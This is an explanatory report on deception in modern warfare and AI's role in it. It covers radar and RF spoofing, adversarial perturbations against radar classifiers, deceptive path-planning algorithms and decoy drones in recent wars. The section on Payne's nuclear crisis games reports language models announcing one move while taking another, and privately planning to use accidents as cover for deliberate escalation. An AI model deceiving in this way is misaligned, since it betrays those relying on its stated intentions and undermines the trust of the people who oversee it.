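The same study shows why readers should be cautious about simulation results. *Collusion-Driven Impersonation Attack on Channel-Resistant RF Fingerprinting* (2025) introduced a rival method that succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time in simulation. When Albousayri and Hamdaoui rebuilt it and tested it on their devices, it worked well only if the forger had full access to the network used to identify devices.

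Decoy signals need to vary, because an analyst who compares 20 false command posts transmitting the same recording will soon see the pattern. A generative model can supply the variation. Dhakal, Shekhar and Niure Kandel (2025), in *Adversarial-Resilient RF Fingerprinting*, trained one on recorded signals from genuine devices. Their aim was defensive, and they also trained a second network to reject any transmitter whose signal it could not confidently match to a known device. They checked the realism of the synthetic signals by plotting them beside real ones, which shows a resemblance but is a weaker test than trying them on a listener who has not seen them before.

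The Pentagon wants to use varied false activity to protect mobile phones. Even without the content of calls, phone data can reveal daily routines, and a sudden quiet period may suggest that a unit is preparing a mission. Military Times' *Pentagon wants to use AI generated personalities for decoy cellphones* (2026) describes a request for small devices that each imitate the phone activity of at least two invented people, and eventually four or more. The false activity must follow realistic patterns of life and eventually be convincing enough to defeat behavioural tracking by advanced AI. The first phase calls only for a design and algorithms.

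An unfamiliar radar is a harder problem because a jammer normally chooses its response from a library of known ones. Reinforcement learning could in principle find a new response during the encounter. The nearest test, *Co-Evolving Zero-Day Jamming* (2026), simulates radio communications, with a jammer that blocks signals instead of falsifying them. The jammer could choose from eight options, combining four power levels with two kinds of interference. Its reward rose when it disrupted the link and fell when it inferred that a detector had noticed it. The jammer had a net gain against a standard detector, but its reward was negative at every signal strength against a new detector that worked during the exchange. A deception jammer would have far more options to choose from, and would get little sign from a real radar of whether a false target had worked.

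The defender's radar can also learn to counter jamming. In *A Unified Anti-Jamming Design in Complex Environments* (2025), a radar uses reinforcement learning to choose its pulses against a jammer that switches among three kinds of jamming. *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization* (2026) describes a radar that learns its opponent's strategy during the encounter, also in simulation.

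Other researchers attack the radar's own AI. Some newer radars use a neural network to recognise the type of jamming they face, so they can choose a countermeasure. In *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026), Xing, Dai and colleagues at a Chinese military university added a small computed disturbance to false-target signals to make such a network misclassify the jamming. They computed the disturbance by averaging over changes in timing, phase and noise, much as designers of adversarial camouflage average over camera angles.

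The study tuned the disturbance on one of nine networks and tested it on the other eight, using each network in turn for a total of 72 pairings. The average success rate beat the best earlier method by 10.36 per cent. The disturbance also has to leave the false target intact, because a signal that no longer matches the radar's pulse fades when the radar filters it. In a simulation of the filter, the false target lost none of its strength. The whole study took place on a computer, with no transmission to a real radar.

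Coordination would matter most when decoys imitate a large raid, because they have to fly like a formation. Calatrava and colleagues list research on groups of drones that share information to jam several radars together. *Multi-Agent Inverse Learning for Sensor Networks* (2025) presents a method a radar could use to infer from the manoeuvres of a group of drones whether they are working together. A defender might use it to pick out decoys that fly independently among aircraft that fly together. This is a reason to coordinate decoys, but not evidence that anyone has done so convincingly.

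### Why the signatures have to agree

By Jones's lemma, a decoy is more convincing if its appearance, radio traffic, sound and behaviour all agree. One missing signature can outweigh several good ones. Suppose an analyst judges from a drone image that a site is equally likely to be a real headquarters or a decoy. If a real headquarters transmits 95 per cent of the time and a decoy has no radio, silence raises the probability of a decoy to about 95 per cent (1 ÷ 1.05). The Estonian company Clarum similarly claims, in promoting its product, that experienced Russian drone operators do not waste ammunition on decoys that emit nothing.

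In the same calculation, if real headquarters stay silent half the time, silence raises the probability that a headquarters is a decoy to only 67 per cent (1 ÷ 1.5). An army that trains its units to transmit less can therefore use simpler decoys.

Signatures also have to be consistent across sensors of the same type. A jammer can time a false echo to look right to one radar receiver, but a second receiver elsewhere will usually place the target at a different point because the signal comes from the jammer. Calatrava and colleagues describe several ways to detect deception with receivers spread out like this. To fool them all, the deceiver has to know where they are or coordinate several jammers.

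AI could make it easier to produce each signature, but a person or other software still has to make the heat, movement and radio traffic follow the same timetable. For example, a program trained on radio recordings would not automatically stop generating traffic when the decoy vehicles drive away.

### After the opponent has examined one

An enemy can study decoys that come down or are captured. Iranian engineers, for example, can also examine the wreckage that revealed the American decoys around Iran. A defender can record a captured decoy's signature, label it and train a classifier to recognise it, much as Stein and colleagues improved a detector with pictures of camouflaged vehicles. Maurin, who served in Ukraine and now runs a decoy company, expects a false signature to work best when an opponent first encounters it, but calls this a hypothesis that no one has demonstrated in battle.

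A decoy loses more value if the opponent finds a difference that its sensors can measure from a distance. Russia has used Gerbera drones since 2024, and Ukrainian forces know well what they are. Anyone who picks one up can see that it is made of foam and has a lens inside, but that does not help a radar operator unless the drone also looks different on radar, for instance in how it flies.

AI-generated variation helps only if it changes the feature that the opponent uses to spot decoys. A hundred different radio scripts are little use if every decoy transmits them with the same odd distortion. As decoys become more realistic, a classifier that the opponent has trained to reject everything resembling them will also start to reject some of the real equipment they imitate.

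## Can software plan a deception?

Software can plan some kinds of deception, at least in simulations. Programs can choose a route that hides where a vehicle is going, and language models playing national leaders have announced one move and made another. The research on routes is more precise because it specifies what an observer should conclude from each step.

### Hiding a destination

Deceptive path planning means finding a route that keeps an opponent from identifying the real destination for as long as possible, for example when a convoy could be heading for any of several towns. Commanders use feints for the same purpose, including in Ukraine, but a program needs an exact account of how the opponent reasons.

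Masters and Sardina (2017), in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, assume an opponent who expects travellers not to waste effort. For each town, the opponent compares the cost of getting there from the convoy's present position with the cost of getting there from the start:

$$\Delta(g) = d(n,g) - d(s,g)$$

- *g* is a candidate destination.
- *s* is the starting point and *n* is the convoy's present position.
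- *d*(*x*, *y*) is the cost of the cheapest route between two points, for example the number of steps.

The lower Δ(*g*) is, the more likely the convoy is heading for *g*. If the convoy started 10 steps from a town and is now 4 steps away, Δ is 4 − 10 = −6. If another town was also 10 steps away and is now 9, its Δ is −1, so the opponent favours the first town. The route the convoy took to its current position doesn't affect Δ, so the deceiver can calculate in advance what the opponent will conclude at every point on the map.

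Masters and Sardina call a step truthful if it leaves the opponent rating the real destination likelier than every other candidate, and deceptive if it does not. A deceptive step may make a false destination look likelier, which resembles misleading deception, or only leave the opponent undecided, which resembles ambiguity-increasing deception. The last deceptive point is the final deceptive step on a route, after which the opponent always rates the real destination likeliest.

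The convoy usually can't keep up the deception until it arrives, because every step within a certain distance of the real destination is truthful. With one false destination, that distance is:

$$r = \frac{d(g_r,g_f) + d(s,g_r) - d(s,g_f)}{2}$$

Here *g<sub>r</sub>* is the real destination and *g<sub>f</sub>* the false one. Suppose both are 10 steps from the start and 8 steps apart. Then *r* = (8 + 10 − 10)/2 = 4. When the convoy is halfway between them, it is 4 steps from each, and Δ is −6 for both. When it moves one step closer to the real destination, Δ becomes −7 for that destination and −5 for the false one, and the deception ends. With several false destinations, the planner calculates *r* for each and takes the smallest.

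On open ground, the convoy's shortest deceptive route is to drive towards the midpoint between the two destinations and then turn towards the real one. The opponent stays undecided until the turn, and the trip takes about 13.2 steps, compared with 10 by the direct route. Driving to the false destination first takes 18 steps, and the deception still ends when the convoy is 4 steps from the real one.

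A false destination beyond the real one works better. If the false destination were 14 steps from the start, *r* would fall to 2. If the real destination lay directly on the way to the false one, *r* would be zero, and the opponent would learn the truth only when the convoy stopped. Whether 4 steps is close enough depends on how fast the opponent can react. A defender's reserves will be too late if they need as long to arrive as the convoy takes to move six steps.

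Masters and Sardina tested several planners on 50 problems, using maps from video games with three false destinations each. The shortest route to the real destination had an average length of 215.9. Going to a false destination first brought the average to 375.2, or 74 per cent longer. The shortest route on which every step stayed deceptive up to the limit averaged 248.7, or 15 per cent longer. Even the shortest routes to the real destination often concealed it at first, because the best routes to different places overlap. Halfway to the limit, 40 per cent of them were still deceptive.

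The simulated opponent in these tests does not expect deception, an assumption Masters and Sardina consider reasonable only for a first or single encounter. A person would probably become suspicious when the convoy reached the false destination and drove on, but the simulated opponent stays deceived until the convoy comes within *r* of the real destination.

### Learning which moves mislead

This method needs a complete map and the cost of every move. Reinforcement learning can do without them, because the program discovers by trial and error how useful each move is for reaching each destination. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, trained a separate set of these values for every candidate destination, real and false. They used the values to estimate what an observer would conclude. In simplified notation:

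$$P(g \mid \text{moves}) \;\propto\; P(g)\,e^{-w(g)}$$

*P*(*g*) is how likely the observer thought destination *g* was beforehand, and *w*(*g*) is how much effort the moves so far would have wasted if *g* were the goal. Suppose the route has wasted 1 step if the goal is A and 3 steps if it is B. An observer with no prior opinion puts the probability of A at 88 per cent. An observer who at first thought B nine times as likely as A puts it at only 45 per cent, and still expects B. This formula and Magruder's principle both imply that a deceiver gains most from a false destination that the opponent already expects.

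One program compares the moves that make progress towards the real destination and picks the one that leaves the observer most uncertain. It drops a false destination once that destination has become implausible, because trying to keep them all plausible made it zigzag. Another program mixes useful moves with deliberately senseless ones. It deceived the observer more, but some of its routes were over four times as long as the non-deceptive route.

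Liu and colleagues also tried the routes on 69 people recruited online, and told them that the traveller might be hiding its destination. After seeing a quarter of a route, the participants did little better than chance at identifying the destination. The programs' routes still misled them, on average, after three-quarters of the route. Early on, they also tended to favour a wrong destination when the traveller was honest, perhaps because they expected a trick. They earned four dollars each and had little reason to try as hard as an intelligence analyst would.

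### An observer that learns

An opponent who watches the same force for months can learn its habits. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with a series of 400 encounters on grids of 49 by 49 and 100 by 100 squares. The observer was a neural network first trained on honest routes. In each encounter it received the first 40 to 60 per cent of a route and estimated the probability of each of five destinations. It was then updated using the whole route and the true destination. The team ran the series 100 times.

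The planning program received a bonus for reaching its destination, but the bonus shrank as the observer assigned that destination a higher probability. At a probability of 80 per cent, the program received only 20 per cent of the bonus.

Liu and colleagues' ambiguous planner did well at first, because the observer had seen few deceptive routes. Its routes barely changed, so the observer learned them and the deception stopped working. A program that adjusted itself after every encounter also fell behind, because it was always adapting to the observer as it was before the observer's latest update. Cao and colleagues' method makes a further adjustment every two encounters, which favours settings that will still work after the observer has learned more. Throughout the 400 encounters, the observer rated the true destination as less likely under this method than under any rival, though the routes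 were slightly longer.

They also tested whether a wrong guess led to a wrong action, which is closer to what military planners want. A simulated pirate chased the traveller by heading for the destination the observer thought most likely. As the observer gained experience, the pirate caught the traveller more often whichever method the traveller used, but the rate rose most slowly with the new one.

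The program received the observer's exact estimates after every encounter, an advantage that real deceivers, such as the Allies with their simulated threat to Norway, rarely have.

These maps are also very simple. A grid with a hundred squares on a side leaves out most of what shapes a real route, such as mud, fuel, weather and other units on the same road. None of the three studies tested a real vehicle or reported that an army has used such a planner in combat. Armed forces are interested, however, and researchers from the U.S. Army Research Laboratory co-wrote one paper on the subject (Fatemi, Suttle and Sadler, 2024). *Deceptive Path Planning via Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Networks* criticises earlier methods for assuming perfect knowledge of the surroundings and for failing on unfamiliar or realistically large problems.

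### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

A deceiver has to plan more than a route. In a crisis, leaders also make statements and threats, and have to judge which ones the other side will believe. A large language model, a generative model that produces text, can at least attempt all of this.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) and Gemini 3 Flash (Google) play against each other as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The seven scenarios included a dispute over minerals, a test of alliances and a threat to a regime's survival.

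On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a signal (a public statement of what it intended) and an action, which did not have to match the signal. Both came from a list of 30 options that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne showed the models only descriptions of the options, but had also given each option a score from −95 to 1,000, and counted a signal and an action as matching if their scores were within 50 points.

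| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action matched signal | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
| Action more aggressive than signal | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| Action less aggressive than signal | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| Games won against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Games won against other models, with deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

When Claude's actions differed from its signals, they were usually more aggressive. GPT-5.2's were more often milder, and Gemini's were more aggressive about as often as they were milder. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, but 70 per cent of its actions scoring between 200 and 500, and 60 per cent of those scoring above 500, were more aggressive than its signals. Payne interprets this as a strategy in which Claude built trust when little was at stake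 and exploited it later.

The scoring probably exaggerates this contrast. A model that announced a diplomatic protest (3 points) and then sent forces across the border (50 points) would count as having done what it announced. Most adjacent nuclear options are at least 75 points apart, so moving one step up the list usually counts as a mismatch. Sorting turns by how aggressive the action was also tends to select turns in which a model went further than it had announced.

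According to Payne, neither side saw the other's signal until both had acted, so a false signal could not mislead the opponent about the move it accompanied. It could only affect the sender's reputation in later turns. Payne also quotes Claude as acknowledging the strategy, but the quoted words do not mention the signal. In them, Claude explains, as the prompt required, why it is going further than the move it expects from its opponent.

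The way the models treated accidents is better evidence of planned deception. When a model chose a nuclear option, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with a more extreme one, and only that model knew the change was an accident. In its private reasoning, Claude noted that an opponent might mistake its accident for deliberate strategy, and that this could provide cover for moving nuclear weapons forward on purpose. Gemini, playing against itself, planned to benefit from seeming more reckless than it was. Both models identified a false belief that an opponent might hold and planned to exploit it, which is close to the military definition of deception.

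Of the models, GPT-5.2 changed its behaviour most between games. Without a deadline, it was restrained and lost every game against the other models, but it won most games that had a deadline. In a game with a 20-turn limit, it was mostly restrained for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack, which an accident turned into all-out war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack. Payne describes GPT-5.2 as exploiting its reputation for restraint, but leaves open whether it meant to. On the turn it attacked, GPT-5.2 signalled the same action it chose.

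One scenario comes close to Schelling's fear of surprise attack. The briefing included intelligence that the opponent was preparing a massive nuclear strike, and a statement that whoever struck first would probably survive. In one game, Gemini launched an all-out attack by the fourth turn. In another, Claude began by returning its forces to their starting positions and noted that it had only moderate confidence in the intelligence. Different models can therefore respond very differently to the same warning.

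### How much depends on the instructions

Payne describes the models' deception as spontaneous, but the game's design encouraged it. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), an essay about the project, Payne explains that the models could announce one intention and act on another. The prompts also described one of the two leaders as cunning and unpredictable. Payne replies that the models swapped roles between games and kept their distinctive habits, so the descriptions cannot explain the differences between them. The descriptions could still have made all three models more deceptive.

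Instructions can change how a model behaves in a war game. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, adapted an earlier game in which eight simulated countries, all run by the same model, chose from 27 kinds of action over 14 days. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and scored each action from −2 for peace moves to 60 for nuclear escalation.

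With the standard settings, the average score was 6.37. It fell by 48 per cent when Elbaum and Panter lowered the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 1 to 0.01. It fell by 57 per cent when they kept the temperature at 1 and asked the model to write down private thoughts about de-escalation before acting. Nuclear actions, which had been rare, disappeared with that prompt. A short summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8 per cent.

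The study tested one model with ten runs per setting, and it measured escalation rather than deception. It also didn't measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims. Still, its results are a reason not to treat the rates in Payne's table as fixed traits of the models. If fewer than 50 words of instruction can halve a model's aggression, other instructions may make it mislead more or less often.

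Payne's results have other limits. Twenty-one games are too few for firm comparisons. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not be what changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. Payne did not run the same games with human players, and all three companies have since released newer models. As Payne acknowledges, a model's written reasoning may not be the real cause of its choice. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game between two nuclear-armed countries led by AI players. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they argue that nobody yet knows what makes such models escalate. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends testing to scenarios about the spread of nuclear weapons and arms control.

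None of these programs does the whole job of a military deception staff, which works backwards from the decision it wants an enemy commander to make. A path planner handles one movement in front of one observer. The models in Payne's games exchanged statements and actions directly, with no spies, satellites or news media in between. A program that planned a whole deception would have to predict how a particular enemy's analysts would interpret what they saw, and armies have few examples to train it on.

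## What have recent wars shown, and how are armed forces responding?

Deception worked repeatedly in the wars of 2022 to 2026, even under near-constant drone and satellite surveillance. In nearly every well-documented case, people devised the deception and other people fell for it. Reports link AI to only a few cases, usually as the suspected target. Much of the evidence comes from the armed forces involved, which have reasons to exaggerate their successes.

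### Russia's decoy drones

The largest case by volume is Russia's air campaign against Ukraine. Since August 2024 Russia has mixed cheap Gerbera and Parodiya drones, most of them unarmed, with armed Shaheds (which it calls Gerans when it builds them itself). The decoys look much like Shaheds on radar. Colonel Yurii Ihnat, a spokesman for Ukraine's air force, told the Associated Press that an incoming drone was "just a point on the radar", according to Ukrinform's *AP: Russians start using thermobaric drones alongside decoys*. Crews could see a drone's speed, direction and altitude but couldn't identify it in flight, so they tried to jam or shoot down everything.

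The use of decoy drones against Ukraine is ambiguity-increasing deception, because Ukraine knows that many of the drones are decoys but not which ones. A lens produces a false radar echo to deceive radar crews and the commanders who assign interceptors. AI has no known part in this deception.

Decoys made up most of an incoming swarm when Ihnat spoke in late 2024, but their share was nearer two-fifths in later counts. Russia launched 5,131 drones in December 2025. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) lists 3,065 of them as strike drones, which leaves 40 per cent as decoys. The German Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2026) counted 5,059 drones in February 2026, about 63 per cent of them Shaheds and most of the rest decoys. For May, the analyst Clément Molin estimated a decoy share of 30 to 40 per cent in Militarnyi's *OSINT* (2026).

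These percentages are less reliable than they look because they come largely from Ukrainian military counts. If crews can't tell decoys from armed drones in flight, someone has to work out the split afterwards, for example from wreckage.

Decoys can also make a defender's interception rate look better than it is. Suppose Russia launches 1,000 drones, 400 of them decoys, and Ukraine reports stopping 900, or 90 per cent. If those 900 include all 400 decoys, Ukraine has stopped 500 of the 600 armed drones, or 83 per cent.

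### Why defenders fire at decoys

A defender who knows that two-fifths of the targets are harmless still has good reason to fire at all of them. If a shot always hits, firing at an unidentified drone is worthwhile when

$$c < (1-q)\,D$$

- *c* is the cost of the shot.
- *q* is the share of drones that are decoys.
- *D* is the damage an armed drone does if it gets through.

If an armed drone would do $1 million of damage and 40 per cent of the drones are decoys, a shot is worth up to $600,000. With 90 per cent decoys, it would still be worth up to $100,000. A sensible defender will therefore rarely hold fire just because a drone might be a decoy, so decoys do harm by using up interceptors.

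That harm depends on how many interceptors the defender has. Suppose a defender with 80 interceptors that never miss faces 60 armed drones. It can stop them all. If the attacker adds 40 decoys that look identical to the armed drones on radar, the defender has 80 interceptors for 100 targets, and on average 12 armed drones get through. With 100 interceptors, the defender would still stop every armed drone, and the decoys would only add the cost of 40 more interceptors.

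### What a decoy costs

Ukraine's military intelligence service (HUR) says that a Gerbera decoy costs a tenth as much as a Geran-2, according to Militarnyi's *Western components found in Russian Gerbera UAV*. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia is committed to advancing drone technology* estimates that a Geran-2 costs $48,800 to produce, which would put a Gerbera at about $5,000. Maurin, writing in October 2026, prices the decoys below $10,000 and a Western surface-to-air missile at several hundred thousand to several million dollars. A defender who fires a $500,000 missile at a $10,000 decoy spends 50 times what the attacker spent.

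A careful defender tries to avoid the mistake behind such ratios. Ukraine has little reason to fire its scarcest missiles at slow drones. Welsch (2026) reports in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX* that Ukraine was very short of interceptors for its American-made Patriot air-defence systems in the summer of 2026, and that Russia exploited the shortage by launching more ballistic missiles.

Ukraine increasingly uses small interceptor drones against slow drones, and began using them on a large scale in 2026. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026) report in *A war of drones* that interceptor sorties rose by nearly 55 per cent between February and March, and that by May the interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 drones of various types. Maurin gives a price of $2,500 for one interceptor, the Sting. Three Stings cost less than a $10,000 decoy, but if a Gerbera really costs $5,000, two Stings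 cost as much as it does. These prices leave out, among other things, the crews' time and the radar time that each false target takes up.

Decoys also use money the attacker could spend on armed drones. By the Ukrainian estimate, ten Gerberas cost as much as one Geran-2. If Ukraine stops 90 per cent of armed drones, an extra Geran-2 has a one-in-ten chance of getting through, so ten decoys are the better purchase only if they help more than 0.1 additional armed drones get through on average. They easily do so when the defender is running out of interceptors, but not when it has plenty. No public data show how often Ukraine has been in each position.

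Ukraine has copied the idea. Maurin mentions a Ukrainian long-range decoy, the Spectr, built to exhaust Russian air defences.

### Faster drones and armed decoys

Russia responded to the cheap interceptors mainly with faster drones. Harasym and colleagues count about 350 jet-powered drones in June 2026 and 1,500 in July. The most common new model, the Geran-4, flies roughly three times as fast as a Geran-2. Ukraine's interception rate fell from 90.1 per cent in June to 86.8 per cent in July, and Welsch attributes most of the fall to faster models of this kind.

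By late November, most of the drones Russia launched at Ukraine were jets. Ukraine's General Staff counted 1,126 jets among about 1,960 drones launched between 22 and 28 November, according to h.ua's *83% російських БпЛА знешкоджено за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026). The same article says that Ukrainian forces shot down 77 per cent of the jets and stopped 91 per cent of the other drones, which included ordinary Shaheds and decoys. From these figures, Vivdych (2026) calculates in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* that Ukraine failed to shoot down 255 jets and failed to stop about 70 other drones.

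The Geran-4's speed should make Russia's existing decoys less useful. The Gerbera, a foam drone with a propeller, can imitate the size of a Geran-4's radar echo but not its speed, so a radar crew that sees a target moving at several hundred kilometres an hour can rule out a Gerbera and send its best interceptors. To make the two hard to distinguish again, Russia would need a faster decoy, which would cost more.

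Russia has also made its decoys more dangerous to ignore. Ihnat warned that Gerberas can carry explosives, according to Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*. According to Molin, Russia fits some decoys with reconnaissance equipment or transponders, which help it locate Ukrainian radars and guide the main wave of attack drones. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research organisation, reported in early 2026 that Gerberas had begun to carry smaller drones deep into Ukraine, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russian Gerbera drones take new role as drone carriers, ISW says* (2026). Ukrainian forces had not found the small drone that one Gerbera delivered.

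In November 2026 HUR described an enlarged version, the Gerbera-2, with a 25-kilogram warhead and a range of 1,200 kilometres. Rushton (2026) reports in *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* that it also has a rear-facing camera to spot Ukrainian interceptors. HUR also says the drone found on Poland's Baltic coast in September was a Gerbera-2 with a warhead. A classifier trained to recognise and discard Gerberas becomes dangerous to the defender once some of them are armed.

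Russia has also tried the reverse, making armed drones look better armed than they are. In Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses*, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, says that Russia puts mock-ups of the R-60 air-to-air missile on Shaheds to intimidate Ukrainian aircrews and draw interceptors. Observers had spotted a Shahed with a real R-60 in late 2025, so aircrews have reason to take the mock-ups seriously.

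### Surprise attacks under constant surveillance

On 6 August 2024, Ukrainian brigades crossed into Russia's Kursk region and surprised Russian commanders, although both armies had drones over the border and Russia had satellites. Ukraine hid the purpose of its troops more than their presence. Ukrainian officers later told reporters that units had moved into the neighbouring Sumy region on the pretext of training and collecting new equipment. Some senior officers learned of the plan about three days beforehand, and many soldiers only the day before.

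The cover story was plausible because Ukraine needed troops near Sumy in case Russia attacked there. Some people on the Russian side noticed the build-up and reported it. On this evidence, Russian sensors detected at least part of the force, but the Russian side misjudged its purpose. That fits Magruder's principle, since few Russian commanders expected an outnumbered opponent to invade. AI is not known to have played a part. The surprise didn't produce a lasting gain, as Russian forces had retaken nearly all of the territory by the end of April 2025.

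Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025, relied on disguise. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, hid 117 small drones under the roofs of wooden cabins. Lorries carried the cabins close to Russian air bases, one of them more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. The roofs then opened by remote control and the drones took off to attack parked bombers. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 and destroyed about 10.

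Russia's air defences were looking for missiles and aircraft coming from outside the country, while the weapons looked like ordinary road freight. The SBU claimed that drones that lost their radio link used AI to continue along a planned route. If so, AI did not hide the weapons but helped them reach their targets after the deception had succeeded.

Three weeks later, the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Seven B-2 bombers flew east from Missouri towards Iran while other B-2s flew west over the Pacific. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the next day that the westward flight was a decoy known to very few planners and leaders. Aviation enthusiasts had followed it through public flight data and radio traffic, and news organisations reported that bombers were heading for Guam. In the U.S. Army's terms, the enthusiasts and journalists were conduits who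 unknowingly passed on the false story.

The Americans' own description leaves little doubt that they attempted a deception, but it doesn't establish that the deception helped. Israel had spent more than a week attacking Iran's air defences, and the B-2 is hard to detect on radar, so the bombers might have got through without the deception. Two days before the strike, the White House also said that President Trump would decide within two weeks whether to attack. That statement may have made Iran less alert, whether or not anyone intended it to. AI had no known role in the decoy flight.

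### Voices and radio calls at the front

The recorded voices at Lyptsi in December 2024 were part of a much smaller operation. They suggested a false location for Ukrainian soldiers, and dozens of ground robots then attacked where the Russians did not expect it, clearing mines and firing machine guns. Ryan and Singer, whose research visits the Ukrainian armed forces supported, describe the voices as digital recordings, not synthetic speech. Their account doesn't separate the effect of the voices from the shock of a robot attack.

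Maurin describes a deception whose effect the deceivers could see. On the night of 5 January 2025, Maurin was in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk. The command post did not know whether Ukrainian forces still held a trench that its men were due to occupy the next day. The Ukrainians knew that Russian forces were listening to their radio. On orders, Maurin pretended over the radio to be in the trench and called for help.

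Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers leave a bunker with an unarmed third person, apparently a prisoner, and check the trench. The command post had learned that the Russians held the position. Maurin says the unit later used the same trick to pretend to hold ground while it evacuated survivors from elsewhere.

In this episode, a person with a radio deceived other people, and neither side used AI. It is good evidence only for the limited claim that deceivers can now see quickly whether a deception is working. Maurin's unit watched the reaction within minutes, whereas in 1944 the Allies had to guess from decoded messages whether their threat to Norway had worked. The episode is still one participant's account, and Maurin has a commercial interest in the subject as the founder of the decoy company Fog Defence.

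### Cases in which software may have been the target

In 2023, satellite images showed car tyres lying on the wings of Russian bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of U.S. Central Command, said in 2024 that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise an aeroplane. Some cruise missiles also compare a camera image with a stored picture as they approach, so the tyres may have been meant to confuse them. This is the clearest reported case of a force trying to fool image-recognition software in the field, and it used no AI. No public evidence shows whether the tyres ever saved a bomber.

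Mannequins are a more recent and weaker case. In November 2026, the Telegram channel Exilenova+ published footage of false Russian positions along roads in occupied Ukraine, with mannequins in military gear posed as air-defence teams. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) reports that the channel's analysts thought this was "likely an attempt to counter AI-powered drones" that find and attack targets on their own.

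Russia had a reason to protect or imitate these teams. In the spring, Ukraine had stepped up its drone attacks on supply routes behind the front. Russia had sent out mobile teams to shoot the drones down, and Ukraine had then begun to attack the teams. But a figure that an AI detector mistakes for a soldier may also fool a pilot watching the same video. The footage can't show whether the Russians meant to fool AI or pilots, so AI is only a possible target.

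Maurin argues that deception should now target the whole automated chain that detects, classifies and selects targets, as well as the enemy commander. The radio call can't support that argument because, as Maurin says, its victims were human. Maurin proposes that decoys would fool classifiers as well as people, but acknowledges that this is unconfirmed and that people still do the targeting in some cases. Maurin also suggests measuring success by whether the enemy spends more on attacking a decoy than the deceiver spent on it, and whether the deception gives the deceiver more freedom to act. Both measures would work even when the deceiver can't tell whether a person or a program was fooled.

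### Decoys in the 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, and evidence about decoys in that war is more fragmentary. The best physical evidence of American decoy use is the wreckage of ADM-160 flying decoys found around Iran. The ADM-160 follows a route that planners load before launch and uses a transmitter to make its radar echo larger, so it doesn't need machine learning.

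For decades, Iran has prepared for air attack through what it calls passive defence, which combines burying and scattering its forces with camouflage and dummy equipment. This makes claims about the war hard to check from a distance, because a burning dummy launcher can look like a real one in a short video filmed from above. American and Israeli totals of destroyed launchers may therefore include dummies, while Iran has an interest in describing real losses as dummies. Investigators would need to examine the wreckage to settle such disputes. Neither side is known to have used AI to make its decoys.

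### How China, the United States and France are responding

Chinese military writers treat "counter-AI warfare" as a subject of its own. Articles in *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the Chinese armed forces, discuss attacks on the data, algorithms and computing power that an opponent's AI relies on. Deception is mainly an attack on data, because a false signature is bad data that arrives through the opponent's own sensors. Chinese military researchers have also done relevant laboratory work, including the experiment in which simulated radar signals made a neural network misidentify a jammer.

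Training and purchases would be better evidence of what Chinese units can do, because a newspaper article can describe an ambition years before any soldier practises it. But outsiders can observe published theory more easily than either. A unit that had learned to defeat a particular American or Taiwanese detector would also have good reason to keep that secret, since the opponent could retrain the detector.

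Deception is emerging as a primary task for uncrewed platforms in the U.S. Army's new concept of operations, according to *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* (Trevithick, 2026). Robots suit this task because a good decoy attracts fire, and commanders would rather not put soldiers beside it. Robots can also move, which most inflatable decoys can't do by themselves.

A convincing decoy still takes equipment away from real units. The U.S. Army's *Like Moths to a False Flame* explains that a false command post has to transmit as a real one does. Real command posts use FM radios and the Army's digital system for tracking and messaging between vehicles, so a commander has to give the decoy some of both. Cheap emitters that imitate those systems would let real units keep more of their equipment, which helps explain the market for such emitters.

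American doctrine also gives small units little guidance on deception. Shaw notes in Small Wars Journal that it leaves deception planning to staffs, from theatre level down to brigades of a few thousand soldiers, and asks the Army to define deception for smaller units too. The CSIS proposal would instead revive specialised "ghost army" units to support large attacks. The two approaches could coexist, but they compete for money, and small units acting alone could contradict the story a central staff is trying to tell.

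AI appears in American military training and purchasing, but mostly at an early stage. In May 2026, soldiers from a psychological operations battalion took experimental AI systems to an exercise with the 82nd Airborne Division in Louisiana, along with drones and updated versions of older deception tools. Soldier Systems Daily's *The Invisible Front* (2026) presents the exercise as a test of the future of psychological operations, but a trial of experimental equipment is not evidence that it deceived anyone. The Pentagon's plan for decoy phones with AI-generated owners is closer to AI-made deception but is still at the design stage.

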